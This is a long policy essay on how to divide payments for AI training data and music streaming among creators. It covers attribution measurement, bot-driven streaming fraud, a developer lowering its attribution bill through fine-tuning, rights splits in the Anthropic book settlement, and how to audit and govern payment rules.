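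This works only if the starting model has not already trained on the five catalogues. Otherwise the comparison would leave out what the model learned from them earlier and undervalue the music the developer had used longest. A developer that licenses music after years of training on it might have to start again with a model not trained on it before anyone could measure the contributions.

Exact Shapley values are impractical with dozens of catalogues, although the developer could still sample combinations of them. The estimates that Zhang and colleagues tested are not accurate enough to replace retraining at this scale, and a fixed payment is better. It could depend on the number of recordings or minutes of music, and on any measure of quality the owners accept. For a single song, neither retraining nor estimation currently gives a result that anyone should base a royalty on.

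For general-purpose models, measurement could help divide money among broad kinds of data such as books, news and code. Results would probably vary widely between experiments, so it would be safer to use them as evidence in a negotiation than in an automatic formula. Within each kind, the money would have to be divided according to something people can count.

Measurement therefore works best for companies with catalogues large enough to affect a model, which can usually bargain over their share without it. A songwriter with forty songs depends on a simpler formula, and someone has to choose it. If the formula pays by number of songs or minutes, the songwriter can at least check those numbers.

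## Who can manipulate a payment rule

A songwriter can check a formula that pays by songs or plays, but a correct calculation is little help if someone has manipulated its inputs. Streaming services have faced this problem for years, mostly from fake listeners. With AI, a developer could train its model in a way that lowers what it owes, and contributors could produce works mainly to collect payments.

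### Fake listeners

Michael Smith, a North Carolina musician, ran the best-documented streaming fraud. Cooke (2026) reports in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* that between 2017 and 2024 Smith uploaded AI-generated tracks, used bots to play them, and made $8 million, which he has agreed to return. According to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026), Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in March 2026, and Judge John Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months in prison in October.

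Popular Science's *Man with AI song catalog ‘defrauds’ streaming services of $10 million* describes a 2017 email in which Smith allegedly calculated that 1,040 bot accounts, each playing about 636 songs a day at half a cent per play, would earn $3,307 a day. That is about $95 a month per account, many times the price of a subscription.

Under pro rata, the extra money comes from other artists. Suppose a service has 1,000 real subscribers who each put 7 into the pool and play 300 songs a month, so the pool is 7,000. A fraudster then opens one account, which also puts in 7, and plays 18,000 songs. The pool rises to 7,007, but the fraudster's tracks now have 18,000 of the 318,000 plays and earn 397. The other artists get 6,610, which is 5.6 percent less than before.

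Under user-centric payment, the fake account can direct only the 7 it contributes, however many songs it plays. If a subscription costs 10, the fraudster loses 3 on each account, and the other artists still receive 7,000.

This protection depends on the fraudster paying for the account. Industry figures told CNM that they expected mass hacking of accounts under user-centric payment, especially accounts whose owners rarely or never listen, and unused places in family subscriptions. The owner of a dormant account would pay the fee, and a single play would send the whole 7 to the fraudster. Some interviewees also thought this would be harder to detect than today's fraud, which usually involves a conspicuous number of plays.

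Fraudsters already try to be less conspicuous. Law360 quotes a 2018 email in which Smith allegedly asked for "a TON of content with small amounts of streams". AI made that content cheap to produce. The 661,440 daily plays in Smith's calculation, spread over 200,000 songs, would average about three per song.

### How much fraud the services find

CNM's *Manipulation des écoutes en ligne* (2023) reports that Spotify classed 1.1 percent of its French streams in 2021 as fraudulent, Qobuz 1.6 percent and Deezer 2.6 percent. CNM estimates that these rates amount to one to three billion streams across the French market. More than 80 percent of the fraud detected on Spotify and Deezer involved tracks outside the 10,000 most played, so a check limited to hits would miss most of it.

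These figures cover only the fraud that the services caught. Each service used its own method, so a higher percentage may reflect better detection rather than more fraud. One service told CNM that a new algorithm had noticeably increased the number of fraudulent streams it found in 2022. Apple Music, YouTube and Amazon Music supplied no data for this study. *Fraud-Proof Revenue Division on Subscription Platforms* (Ghosh, Neoh and colleagues, 2025) cites an unofficial estimate that the industry loses $300 million a year.

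### Whether pro rata can resist fake plays

*On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule* defends pro rata by arguing that services catch the most extreme accounts. In its model, artists can buy fake accounts, but each account can make only so many plays before the service notices. Suppose an account costs 12 a month, 10 for the subscription and 2 to run it. If it plays as many songs as the average listener, it earns back only about 7, so to break even it must play 12/7 times the average, or about 514 songs in the example above. If the service removes every fake account that plays more than that, even the smallest artist gains nothing by cheating.

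A service could also mix the two formulas. If it divided half the pool pro rata and half by the user-centric formula, a fake account would have to play about 729 songs to break even, which would give the service more room for error.

When detection is weaker, fraud in the model still has a limit, because each fake play lowers the value of the next one, but that limit can be very high. If fake accounts can play three times the average without being detected, there could be up to 1.8 fake plays for every real one, and real plays would then earn little more than a third of the pool.

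In the model, a minimum such as Spotify's 1,000 streams a year can also increase fraud. If the minimum is slightly above the number of plays that cheating artists would otherwise have chosen, they buy more fake plays to reach it, and every artist ends up worse off.

Ghosh and colleagues are less confident about detection. They prove that under pro rata, finding the small group of artists who could have gained most from fake accounts is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. Services may still catch many frauds in practice. More important for choosing a formula, they also prove that any rule that keeps all artists' pay per play within a fixed ratio of one another leaves room for profitable fake accounts.

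Ghosh and colleagues propose a compromise in which no account can direct more than its own fee and the service takes a larger cut from light listeners. When applied to the listening histories of about 583,000 people, this rule generally made pay per play more equal than user-centric payment did, especially when the service kept a substantial share of revenue.

### How a developer could lower its own bill

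An AI developer has more control over its payments than a streaming artist does, because it trains the model that attribution scores depend on. *FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp et al., 2026), a workshop paper from Dartmouth College, tests what a developer could do even when an honest third party measures attribution. The third party has authentic copies of the books, chooses the attribution method and examines the model the developer actually uses. The developer doesn't know the method and never sees a score.

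The researchers trained a small language model on 20 public-domain books, including *Moby-Dick* and *Jane Eyre*. They treated 15 books as requiring payment to their authors and the other five as free to the developer, and repeated the test with five different splits. The model continued 200 passages from the books. At 1,000 points in its text, the third party divided the money equally among the 1,000 training examples with the highest scores. The authors received 72 cents of every dollar, close to their three-quarters share of the books.

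The developer then trained the model further with techniques that companies commonly use. In the strongest version, the authors' share under TRAK fell by 62.5 percent, to 26 cents. Under LoGra, another attribution method, it fell by 16.7 percent, to 60 cents. The worst-hit author's share under TRAK fell from 13 cents to 1 cent. The credit moved to the five free books, so the developer in effect kept the money.

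The model's text still resembled the authors' work. The researchers asked another AI model which of the 20 books each continuation sounded like. It chose the right book 82 percent of the time, up from 67 percent before the further training.

Both methods use gradients, which shrink once the model has learned a text well, so a well-learned book tends to score lower than text the model has learned less well. A developer can therefore owe an author less even when its model has learned more from that author's work.

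Nobody in this experiment falsifies a number or breaks the payment rule, and an auditor who recomputed every payment would get the same result. The developer could also defend the extra training as routine, which would make it hard to prove that the motive was to save money.

The experiment doesn't show that commercial developers could save money this way without damaging their products. The model had only about 11 million parameters, and the researchers tested two attribution methods on books in English. In the strongest version, next-token accuracy (the fraction of characters the model predicted correctly in unseen passages by the authors) fell from 0.681 to 0.484. In the mildest version it fell only to 0.605, but the authors' share also fell by much less, 9.1 percent under TRAK and 6.9 percent under LoGra. The AI judge tested whether the text sounded like a particular book, not whether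 it was good.

A developer would compare the saving with the damage to the model. If authors receive 5 percent of its revenue, cutting their share by 62.5 percent saves about 3 percent of revenue, and the developer could easily lose more than that in sales with a much worse model. The risk would be serious if larger models allowed similar savings with little loss of quality. Keating and colleagues plan tests on larger models and say that their argument doesn't apply to every payment scheme based on attribution.

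### Works made for the formula

The same weakness in the scores could benefit dishonest contributors. Keating and colleagues cite research in which contributors manipulate the scores, including a finding that items the model predicts badly earn more. Someone could therefore be paid more for strange text that does not improve the model.

Contributors could also register the same work several times. Ghosh and colleagues test whether a streaming artist gains by splitting into several names. Under pro rata and user-centric payment, the artist gains nothing, because the same plays are divided among the names. Under the even split, a form of the Shapley value, the artist does gain. If a subscriber's payment of 6 is divided among three artists, each gets 2. If one of them uses two names and the subscriber plays both, each of the four names gets 1.5, so that artist gets 3.

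Shapley payments for training data have a similar problem. In the earlier example of three catalogues, A and B were near-duplicates that together added 60 to the model's value, and each received 30. If A's owner registers a copy of A as a fourth catalogue, the three near-identical catalogues split the 60, so A's owner gets 40 and B's owner gets 20, although the model is no better. Leave-one-out payments allow a different kind of harm. Catalogue C earned 40 because nothing else could replace it, so anyone could reduce its score to 0 by adding a copy.

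A rule that pays per item is the easiest to exploit. A pool of 100,000 split equally among a million images pays 0.10 per image. If someone adds 250,000 AI-generated images, the rate falls to 0.08 and that person collects a fifth of the pool.

Music services already receive generated works on this scale. The French Sénat's *Le Centre national de la musique en mode majeur* (2026) cites Deezer's figure that AI produces 44 percent of the new recordings delivered each day, and puts the resulting loss of revenue for human artists at up to 8 percent. A track earns streaming royalties only when a person or a bot plays it, so generated music's share of royalties can be much smaller than its share of deliveries. An AI pool that paid by item would pay each generated track its full share as soon as someone registered it.

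Some listeners choose generated music, so it isn't necessarily fraudulent. Whoever writes the rule has to decide whether generated works qualify for payment, because better fraud detection won't settle that question. Copying is a clearer case of fraud. The Danish Rights Alliance, which acts for rightsholders, reports that 37 tracks by a man convicted of using bots were edited versions of other musicians' work. He was for a time the 46th highest-earning musician in Denmark.

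### Removing the reason to cheat

The best protection against manipulation by a developer is to make the total it owes independent of the scores. In the Dartmouth experiment, the developer saved money because credit moved to books that cost it nothing. If the 15 authors were guaranteed 72 cents of each dollar and the scores only divided that amount among them, moving credit to those books would save the developer nothing. The developer could still favour one author over another, and might have a reason to if it owned one of the catalogues. A statutory levy on revenue provides this protection automatically. A collecting society or record company could also write it into a licence, but an individual songwriter rarely has the bargaining power.

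A fixed fee for each catalogue is harder to manipulate, because neither side can change the amount after signing. Any private party can agree to one. If the fee depends on the number of works, it should cover only works that existed before the parties announced the formula, or contributors will have a reason to add more. But genuine new works then have to wait for the next agreement.

Paying by group helps against copies. If A and its copy count as one catalogue, A's owner receives 30 again. Somebody has to decide which works belong together and who really owns them. A collecting society already identifies its members and has their bank details, so it is better placed to do this than a developer. A regulator could require the same checks from every body that distributes money under a statutory scheme. Grouping helps less against strangers who register copies of each other's works, since they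 have different names and bank accounts.

Using several attribution methods at once gives only partial protection. If the third party at Dartmouth had averaged TRAK and LoGra, the authors would have received about 43 cents, 40 percent less than before. If it had used whichever method paid them more, they would have lost 16.7 percent. Both methods rely on gradients, so they erred in the same direction. A large gap between methods could also prompt an investigation, but the methods Zhang and colleagues tested on music gave widely different results even without tampering. A society or a large rightsholder could demand a second method in its contract, and a regulator could require one for everybody.

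### Delay, penalties and tests

Delaying payment gives the payer time to investigate. One streaming service told CNM that it leaves suspicious plays out of its regular reports while it investigates and sends labels and distributors a daily list of them. An AI developer could similarly base each payment on several versions of its model, so that one round of training mattered less. Either party could propose such terms, and a society could apply them to its own payments. But a delay does not detect fraud by itself. Smith's fraud lasted seven years, and according to Cooke, Smith lied when services asked about the plays. Holding back all payments would also hurt honest contributors who need the money, so it is better to hold back only the suspicious part.

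To deter fraud, penalties have to exceed what the fraudster gained. If the authorities catch one fraudster in four and only recover the money, fraud is still profitable on average. At that rate, the total penalty would have to be at least four times the gain, or include something else fraudsters fear, such as prison. The Music Fights Fraud Alliance, an industry group, told the court in Smith's case that people commit this fraud partly because they see little legal risk. Prosecutors had asked for a sentence closer to four years.

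Prosecutions are also slow. The Rights Alliance reported the Danish case in 2018, and the first conviction came in March 2024. Music Business Worldwide's *Court increases prison sentence for Danish man convicted of streaming fraud* reports that an appeal court later raised the sentence from 18 to 24 months.

Streaming services can act faster than the criminal courts by withholding royalties, removing tracks and charging for fake plays, but they sometimes penalise the wrong person. CNM notes that someone can buy fake plays for an artist who knows nothing about them, or to get a rival's track removed. Detection by user account, which Deezer and Qobuz use, also produces false positives. In the procedure CNM describes, the service notifies the rightsholder, who checks with the artist and can offer an explanation before any penalty. Collecting societies would need a similar procedure before withholding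 a member's income.

Penalties are less useful against a developer that lowers its bill through ordinary training, since it has broken no rule. A contract or law could forbid training done to reduce payments, but someone would have to prove that this was the developer's purpose.

It makes sense to test a payment rule before anyone adopts it. Keating and colleagues call for tests that assume authors, AI companies and users all pursue their own interests while following the rules. Ghosh and colleagues do something similar in theory for streaming, by defining each kind of manipulation and working out which formulas make it unprofitable. To test a rule for AI, one team could try to lower the developer's bill without making the model worse, while another tried to raise a contributor's payment without making the model better. If either team succeeded, the rule would need changing before anyone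 used it to pay contributors.

A developer could run such a test itself, but it would have little reason to publish a weakness that saved it money. A society could make the test a condition of buying attribution scores, as STIM could with Sureel. The society would still need the developer's cooperation, because a test on a small model is weak evidence about a large one. A regulator could require developers to provide access to their full-size models and could repeat the test when the models change.

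## Whether the money reaches the people who made the works

Even when nobody cheats, a payment goes to whoever owns the rights, and many musicians and writers have signed theirs away. A streaming service pays labels and distributors for recordings, and publishers and collecting societies for songs. Private contracts then determine what the artist or songwriter receives.

Suppose a musician's tracks earn €10,000 in recording royalties in a year. If the musician released them through a distributor that keeps 15 percent, the musician receives €8,500. If the musician signed with a label that pays a 20 percent royalty, the musician's share is €2,000. Labels also commonly pay an advance and then keep the artist's royalties until they have recovered it. With an advance of €30,000, this musician would receive no royalties for 15 years. The percentages are invented, but both kinds of contract are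 common.

The simulations of streaming formulas leave these contracts out. In the French study of Deezer, user-centric payment raised royalties for classical music by 24 percent, one of the larger gains for any genre. A classical musician on the label contract would earn €2,480 instead of €2,000, about as much as if the label had raised the royalty from 20 to 25 percent.

According to the French Senate, 90 percent of streamed artists earn less than €1,000 a year. Small audiences must explain much of this, because no payment formula pays a lot for a few plays. The figure doesn't separate artists with small audiences from any whose labels keep most of what their music earns.

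### Makers in the public AI deals

There is less public information about AI payments. Jia and colleagues gathered their 73 deals from public reports and filings and checked them against other people's lists. Of these deals, 26 cover news, 16 images, 15 academic writing and 14 posts by ordinary users. OpenAI is the buyer in 24. The sample leans toward large, English-language and American agreements, and leaves out anything companies kept private.

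Only six of the deals mention a revenue share, and how much this matters depends on the kind of work. Staff reporters at newspapers earn a salary, so they were paid for their work even if a news deal shares no revenue. Freelancers may have sold an article for a single fee years before anyone wanted it for training. Journals usually don't pay academic authors, and forums don't pay their users.

Jia and colleagues blame three faults in the market:

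- **Invisible provenance:** information about who made a work, and on what terms, often disappears when someone copies it. They cite an audit of more than 1,800 datasets in which over 70 percent lacked licence information.
- **Asymmetric bargaining power:** platforms negotiate with developers, while the people who supply the content can only accept the platform's standard terms.
- **Inefficient price discovery:** buyers often pay a lump sum, which stays the same however useful the data turn out to be.

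The researchers argue that the faults reinforce one another. Makers who can't show what they contributed are in a weak position to bargain, so they end up with a one-off payment or nothing, and then have no financial reason to keep good records. This is plausible, though a list of deals can't establish cause and effect. The researchers propose a marketplace that would log the source of each item and estimate a dataset's value through small trial runs, but they haven't built it.

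Makers may receive little even when a platform shares the money, as Shutterstock's payments show. Freethink's *Shutterstock will sell AI images* reported that it wasn't clear what percentage of the income the company would keep. PetaPixel's *Shutterstock May Have Paid Out Over $4 Million* (2023) reported that the photographer Robert Kneschke asked 58 others what they had received. The average rate was $0.0078 per image. A few large portfolios raised the average size to 6,343 images, so the median better reflects a typical contributor's earnings. Multiplying the median portfolio of 2,112 images by the median rate of $0.0069 gives about $15.

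The photographers could compare rates with one another, but they couldn't check whether Shutterstock had put the right amount into the fund. No image library appears to have published its current rate per image. Shutterstock says that its fund has paid hundreds of thousands of artists and that only about 1 percent of contributors have opted out of data deals. Some of those who stayed in may be content with the terms, but many people wouldn't bother to look for the opt-out setting over $15.

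### How the book settlement divided each payment

The Anthropic settlement is a rare case in which the public can follow money from an AI company to individual authors. The *Status Report* (2026) from Class Counsel, the lawyers for the authors and publishers, sets out the first distribution. The fund would hold about $1,083 million. The lawyers subtracted $71.1 million for their fees and a combined $20.9 million for expenses, a reserve for future costs, and awards to the three lead plaintiffs. That left $991 million for 449,731 titles, or $2,203.56 per title.

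The judge's control over deductions left about $191 more for each title. The lawyers had asked for $187.5 million in fees over the whole settlement, and the court awarded $101.6 million. Labels and image libraries rarely have to justify to a judge what they keep.

Each title received $2,203.56, but the author's share depended on the contract. An author who owned all the rights, for example through self-publishing, was due the full amount. Under the default split with a trade publisher, the author was due half, or $1,101.78. Some textbook publishers claimed 90 percent, which would leave the author $220.36. Contracts could therefore make one author's payment ten times another's. By comparison, switching the streaming formula in the French study changed rap's royalties by about a fifth.

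The Authors Guild's *Important Information Regarding Anthropic Copyright Settlement Claim Notices* (2026) says that most trade contracts specify how author and publisher share money recovered from infringers, but very few textbook contracts do. Many educational publishers argued that the ordinary royalty rate should apply instead, so an author with a 10 percent royalty would get 10 percent of the award.

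One of them, Sage, wrote to its authors before the claims deadline to say so, and warned that those who chose another figure might wait longer for their money. Publishers Weekly's *Sage Publishing Agrees to Send New Email to Authors* reports that the Textbook & Academic Authors Association asked the court to order a correction after a member alerted it to the email. The association withdrew the request once Sage agreed to send a new email. An author acting alone would have had trouble getting Sage to do that.

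In early September the settlement administrator showed all claimants what their co-claimants had asked for. Hershberger (2026), in *Widespread Problems as Authors Receive Anthropic Settlement Notices*, reported that some publishers had claimed 100 percent by mistake and that the administrator corrected their forms. Hershberger also reported that some literary agents had claimed 15 percent, although agents don't own the rights and can't claim from the fund.

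Old books were harder cases. Many contracts return the rights to the author once a book goes out of print, and authors who thought this had happened claimed the full payment while their publishers claimed half. According to the Authors Guild, the split depends on who held the rights on 10 August 2022, the later of the two download dates. The Guild advised authors without a letter confirming that their rights had been returned to upload a signed statement, and asked publishers to withdraw claims on books that hadn't sold a copy in more than ten years.

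Claimants had 60 days to settle a disagreement themselves before the administrator would try to mediate. The wait for payment puts more pressure on an author who needs the money than on a publisher with thousands of titles. The US District Court for the Northern District of California ordered that the evidence each side gives the Special Master, including contracts, stay sealed, so other authors can't learn from it. According to *Anthropic Settlement* (Powers, 2026), a frustrated claimant's blog post, the administrator told claimants in November that they could submit disputes over the first payments only once. The parties' final accounting must cover recurring complaints and should give a better idea of how common these problems were.

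Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*, reports that the first payments reached authors in the week of 23 November. Anthropic had until September 2027 to pay the last $450 million, or less time if it raised money in certain ways. According to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026), Anthropic's stock market listing in November made that sum due within 30 days.

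Some authors got nothing because their publishers had not registered their books. Only books registered with the US Copyright Office in time qualified, and some contracts made registration the publisher's job. The Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* notes that Macmillan offered to compensate authors whose books it had failed to register. In September the Authors Guild (2026) called on other publishers to do the same.

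An artist on a streaming service normally has no comparable way to challenge the split with a label. But such a procedure costs money. The reserve for future costs, which includes the administrator's fees, is about $40 a title. That is reasonable when a title earns $3,000, but it is more than twice a photographer's $15.

### What labels and publishers contribute

Publishers and labels have a good reason for wanting a share, since they pay for works before anyone knows whether they will sell. Suppose a label spends €50,000 on each of ten albums. Nine of them earn €20,000 each and one earns €500,000, so the label takes in €680,000 after spending €500,000. If it pays artists 20 percent of the income, it has €44,000 left. If a law made it pay them half, it would lose €160,000 and might finance fewer albums. An artist who looks only at the successful album sees that the label kept €400,000 of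 the €500,000.

Labels and publishers also negotiate with developers and sue them, which few artists could afford to do. Musicians can already keep most of their royalties by using a distributor, but many still choose a label.

This defence works better for new recordings than for old ones. A label that financed an album in 1995 didn't count on money from AI, so giving musicians more of that money can't undo the investment. It could still affect new albums if the label pays for them out of income from its old catalogue. A half share for the publisher, the default in the book settlement, seems defensible on these grounds, since according to the Authors Guild it reflects the industry's usual contracts. That share seems harder to justify for a book the publisher let go out of print twenty years ago, because it is less clear what the publisher contributes.

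Copyright owners sometimes claim that payment for AI training is a human right. Elena Izyumenko of the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law examines this claim in "A Human Right to AI Remuneration?", posted on 16 October 2026. According to Rijo (2026), in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*, Izyumenko accepts that creators should share in the value of AI but points out that licence fees go to whoever owns the copyright. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights protects people's interests in works they authored, and a record company that bought the copyright is not the author.

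A legislature that justifies a payment by the rights of creators has to make sure that creators get it. Izyumenko finds weaknesses in both usual alternatives to licensing, a general levy for culture and a legal right for each creator to be paid. A levy may fund institutions and new projects rather than the people who made the works, and the value of an individual right depends on the rate and on who handles the money.

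### Protecting makers who have signed their rights away

The main remedies are a reserved share for makers, a direct payment that bypasses the label, and a claim that no contract can take away. Suppose an AI developer pays €10,000 for training on recordings by the musician with the 20 percent royalty and €30,000 of the advance still to recover.

| Rule | Credited to the musician | Cash the musician receives |
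|---|---|---|
| Contract only | €2,000 | €0 |
| Half reserved for the musician, but paid through the label | €5,000 | €0 |
| Half paid directly by a collecting society | €5,000 | €5,000, less the society's costs |

In the first two cases, the label keeps the money to recover its advance. A reserved share helps this musician right away only if the law also stops the label from keeping it. A direct payment avoids this problem and can reach session musicians who played for a single fee and get no royalties. But the society has to know who played, and records for old recordings are often poor.

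Neither remedy is safe if the musician can sign it away, so creators have to keep the claim after they transfer the copyright. Lawyers call this a residual remuneration right. On its own, this right guarantees only that a claim exists, so a legislature could still set the rate close to zero. The three remedies work best together, as in Open Future's proposal.

*Author remuneration in the streaming age* (Senftleben and Izyumenko, 2025) describes existing EU rules that favour royalties over lump sums and allow creators to seek better terms after signing. Creators who use these rules have to challenge a label or publisher they may depend on for their next contract. Some member states could instead combine residual rights with compulsory collective licensing, so that a collecting society demands payment on creators' behalf.

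The legal scholar Christophe Geiger wants a law requiring that authors be paid directly whenever a company trains AI commercially on protected works. Infojustice notes that similar payments already exist in Europe, sometimes split equally between authors and producers. Geiger's scheme would replace the present right to opt out, and Wolters Kluwer warns that mandatory schemes may reduce authors' freedom to a mere claim for money. That would be a real loss for a self-published novelist, but would matter much less to people who no longer control their works. Initiative Urheberrecht, which represents German authors and performers, complains that Germany's film rules transfer film authors' rights to the producer, so these authors can't opt their works out of AI training.

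Labels and publishers would also adjust. In the example, a direct payment of half leaves the label with €5,000 in cash instead of €10,000, so it could offer new artists a smaller advance. Those artists would then give up guaranteed money now for uncertain money later, which many would dislike. The label can't reduce the advances of artists who signed decades ago and have already spent the money. So direct payment would best protect the makers of older works, who had no chance to bargain over AI.

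Lawmakers would also have to define who counts as a maker. In the United States, the employer is legally the author of what employees write as part of their job. A payment reserved for "authors" would therefore go to a newspaper rather than its staff reporters, unless the law also named the reporters.

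## How to make a rule auditable and contestable, and who should hold each power

After lawmakers or negotiators have decided who counts as a maker, somebody has to turn that decision into payments the makers can check. A sound procedure has to cover every step from the written rule to the corrected payment, because a gap in one step can undermine the others. In music streaming, Deloitte could recompute French payments only because platforms had agreed to supply the data, and the body that collects for American songwriters had Spotify's reports but couldn't stop the company from reclassifying its subscriptions. Most of the steps are the same whether the rule comes from a contract, a members' vote or a statute.

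### The rule, the register and the log

Whoever controls the rule should publish it in full, with a version number and the date it takes effect. GVL (2021), the German collecting society for performers and record producers, publishes numbered versions of its distribution plan. The plan governs every payment to a rightsholder, so a rightsholder's separate agreement with a customer can't change anyone's share.

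A rule for AI needs more detail than one for radio. It has to list the models it covers and specify how to treat overlapping works and AI-generated ones. If payments depend on attribution scores, it must also name the method and its settings. Zhang and colleagues advise platforms to compare several methods instead of committing to one, and the platform could publish the comparison alongside the rule.

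The next requirement is a register that links each work to its owners, their shares and the accounts to pay. It can't simply copy the information that comes with a dataset, because the dataset audit that Jia and colleagues cite also found error rates above 50 percent in the licence information that was present. Makers therefore need to be able to search and correct the register, and whoever runs it has to keep looking for missing makers.

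The German Federal Ministry of Justice's *Act on the Management of Copyright and Related Rights by Collecting Societies* (2016) sets a timetable for that search. A collecting society that receives money in 2026 must normally pay it out by the end of September 2027. By the end of December 2027, the society must tell its members which works it couldn't match to an owner, and within another year it must publish the list. It can treat the money as undistributable only after the end of 2029, and only if it has made the required efforts.

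The developer also has to keep a log for every calculation. It should record the model version, the data that trained it, and the outputs or test results behind the scores. Jia and colleagues want such records to include even small contributions, which is difficult when one model draws on millions of creators. How much each source matters also depends on the developer's filters and training settings, and on chance. Jia and colleagues suggest building the logging into the software developers already use for training, so that it happens automatically.

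Storage is a smaller problem. A model with 400 billion parameters takes up 800 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a developer could afford to keep every version it has sold.

An auditor also needs to know that nobody has rewritten the log. On the day it makes an entry, the developer can give the auditor a hash, which is a short code computed from the file. Any later change to the file produces a different hash, and the hash doesn't reveal the file's contents.

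A hash can't show that the log was complete to begin with. Farchy and Blain describe a technique that could help, in which owners mark their data before a developer trains on it. An auditor could look for traces of the marked works in the model and check whether the log lists those works. The technique doesn't work for models that have already finished training.

### What a sample can check

Suppose an AI music service has a pool of $10 million for the year. An independent auditor draws 10,000 of its outputs at random and credits each to a single catalogue. Real outputs draw on many catalogues, but this keeps the arithmetic simple. Each sampled output represents $1,000 of the pool.

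The auditor's estimate of a catalogue's share will be slightly off because of chance. The typical size of this error, called the standard error, is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the catalogue's true share and n is the number of outputs in the sample. For a catalogue with a 1 percent share, it is 0.0995 percentage points, or $9,950. The catalogue should receive $100,000, and 95 percent of samples would give a figure within about $19,500 of that. If the service has paid $100,000 and the sample points to $130,000, the auditor has good reason to investigate. An underpayment of 10 percent would usually escape notice.

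For a catalogue with a 0.01 percent share, the correct payment is $1,000 and the standard error is also $1,000. On average the sample contains one of its outputs, and there is a 37 percent chance that it contains none. To estimate the payment within 10 percent in 95 percent of samples, the auditor would need about 3.8 million outputs. If it costs 50 cents to recompute the credit for one output, the audit would cost $1.9 million, nearly a fifth of the pool.

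Grouping small catalogues solves most of this problem. A thousand catalogues of that size together have a 10 percent share, worth $1 million, and an auditor can estimate it from the sample of 10,000 outputs to within about $59,000, or 6 percent. The members can then divide the money by something they can count, such as the number of songs. If each catalogue has the same number, each payment of $1,000 is accurate to within about $59. A fixed fee requires no sample. Small contributors therefore need group payments or fixed fees, because they could not check an individual score with any affordable audit.

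The same sample is more useful if the service has already scored every output and logged the results. The auditor can then recompute the 10,000 sampled credits and compare each with the log, without estimating anyone's share. If they all match, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 of all credits are wrong, or about $3,000 of the pool. Errors of that size are small for the pool as a whole, but they could still wipe out the payments of three small catalogues.

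The auditor has to draw the sample, and only after the developer has deposited the hash of its log. Otherwise, the developer could prepare the outputs it expects to show. A perfect match proves only that the service applied its method as published, not that the method measures contribution well. It also doesn't rule out the problem that Keating and colleagues demonstrated, in which a developer lowers its bill through ordinary training even though an independent third party does all the measuring.

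### Changes, statements, complaints and corrections

Anyone who wants to change the rule should first apply the new version to last year's data and publish the results for each group of payees. For example, a writers' society that planned to switch from payment per title to payment per word might announce that the change would have moved $400,000 of last year's money from poets to novelists. It should publish this early enough for the poets to object, perhaps 90 days ahead. If they raise a serious objection, the old rule should stay in force until someone independent has considered the objection.

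That default would make the party that wants the change bear the delay, whereas in the audiobook dispute songwriters bore it. An urgent change, such as one that stops a new kind of fraud, could take effect at once and lapse after a few months unless it is approved through the normal procedure.

Each payee also needs a statement with enough numbers to recalculate the payment. Suppose the $10 million pool belongs to writers, and the society holds back 5 percent for corrections. Poetry's 2 percent share is then $190,000, which comes to $2 for each of the 95,000 registered poems. A poet with 40 poems receives $80, and up to $4.21 more when the society releases the reserve. The poet can check the number of their own poems and the multiplication, and the auditor can confirm the size of the pool, the total number of poems and poetry's share. The statement should also say which version of the rule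 was used and give the deadline for complaints.

The German act calls for "effective and timely" complaint procedures but sets no deadline. A rule for AI could give the society 60 days to respond and let the payee go straight to an outside body if it misses the deadline. When a complaint uncovers an error, the society should correct it for everyone affected. Otherwise, if the society miscounted poems, only the poet who complained would get the few dollars owed.

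Correcting past payments takes money, and it is much easier to hold some back than to ask payees to return it. In the United States, cable companies pay into a pool for the right to retransmit television and radio broadcasts. If the copyright owners can't agree on how to divide it, the judges who make up the Copyright Royalty Board decide. The Board's *Distribution of 2004, 2005, 2006, 2007, 2008, and 2009 Cable Royalty Funds* (2013) records that the judges held back $20 million of the cable money from those six years until the remaining disputes were over. They also held back $13 million from a similar pool paid by satellite companies.

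In a letter dated 24 July 2026, the US Copyright Office's licensing staff told several groups of claimants that they had received too much from the old pools, and asked them to repay the excess with interest by 5 August. According to Interested Parties (2026), a motion by broadcasters and music societies including ASCAP and BMI, the letter cited an order that they weren't allowed to see. The music societies checked their own records and found that the alleged overpayment from one fund was nearly ten times what they had received from it in six years. They believe the staff had to guess, because only confidential settlements between the claimants recorded how much each had received from each fund.

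Joint Sports Claimants (2026) also asked the judges to suspend the repayment. The case docket, the Copyright Royalty Board's *Distribution of the 2004, 2005, 2006, 2007, 2008 and 2009 Cable Royalty*, shows that a public version of the order appeared on 10 August, five days after the payment date. On 20 August the parties were still filing replies, and the judges had not ruled on their motions. The claimants may be wrong about the amounts, but they had to answer a demand for money, some of it from pools more than twenty years old, before they could read the order or check the calculation.

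The judges can also release part of a pool early, but every claimant entitled to the money must first sign an agreement to return any excess, as the Copyright Royalty Board explains in a notice on satellite royalties. This is reasonable for a few organisations with lawyers, but not for a million songwriters who each receive $12.

The society running an AI pool should therefore keep a reserve so that it can correct errors without asking for money back. For a $10 million pool, a 5 percent reserve is $500,000, enough to correct a 20 percent underpayment to catalogues that should have received $2.5 million in total. After two years, the society could distribute what remained by the same formula as the original payment. If errors exceeded the reserve, it could take the difference from the next pool. GVL already adds unused reserves and recovered overpayments to later distributions.

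### Who should hold each power

These steps involve five separate powers: setting the principle, computing the payments, auditing them, hearing appeals and changing the rule. A party that computes payments shouldn't be the only one to check them, and a party with money at stake shouldn't be able to change the rule alone. The three positions on who should govern the rule differ on who should hold each power.

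| Power | Private contracts | Contributors' organisations | Statute and public fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the principle | Developer and large rightsholders | Members' assembly | Legislature |
| Computing payments | Developer or a firm it hires, then labels and platforms | Society's staff, with the developer's data | Collecting societies, with the developer's data |
| Auditing | Auditor named in the contract; without one, the developer checks itself | Members' auditor checks the society; without access rights, the developer checks itself | Regulator with technical staff |
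| Hearing appeals | Arbitrator or court for those who signed; for other payees, the label or platform checks itself | Society's complaints office, which checks itself, then a court | Independent tribunal; if the regulator hears appeals, it checks itself |
| Changing the rule | The parties that signed | Members' assembly | Legislature, or a regulator within set limits |

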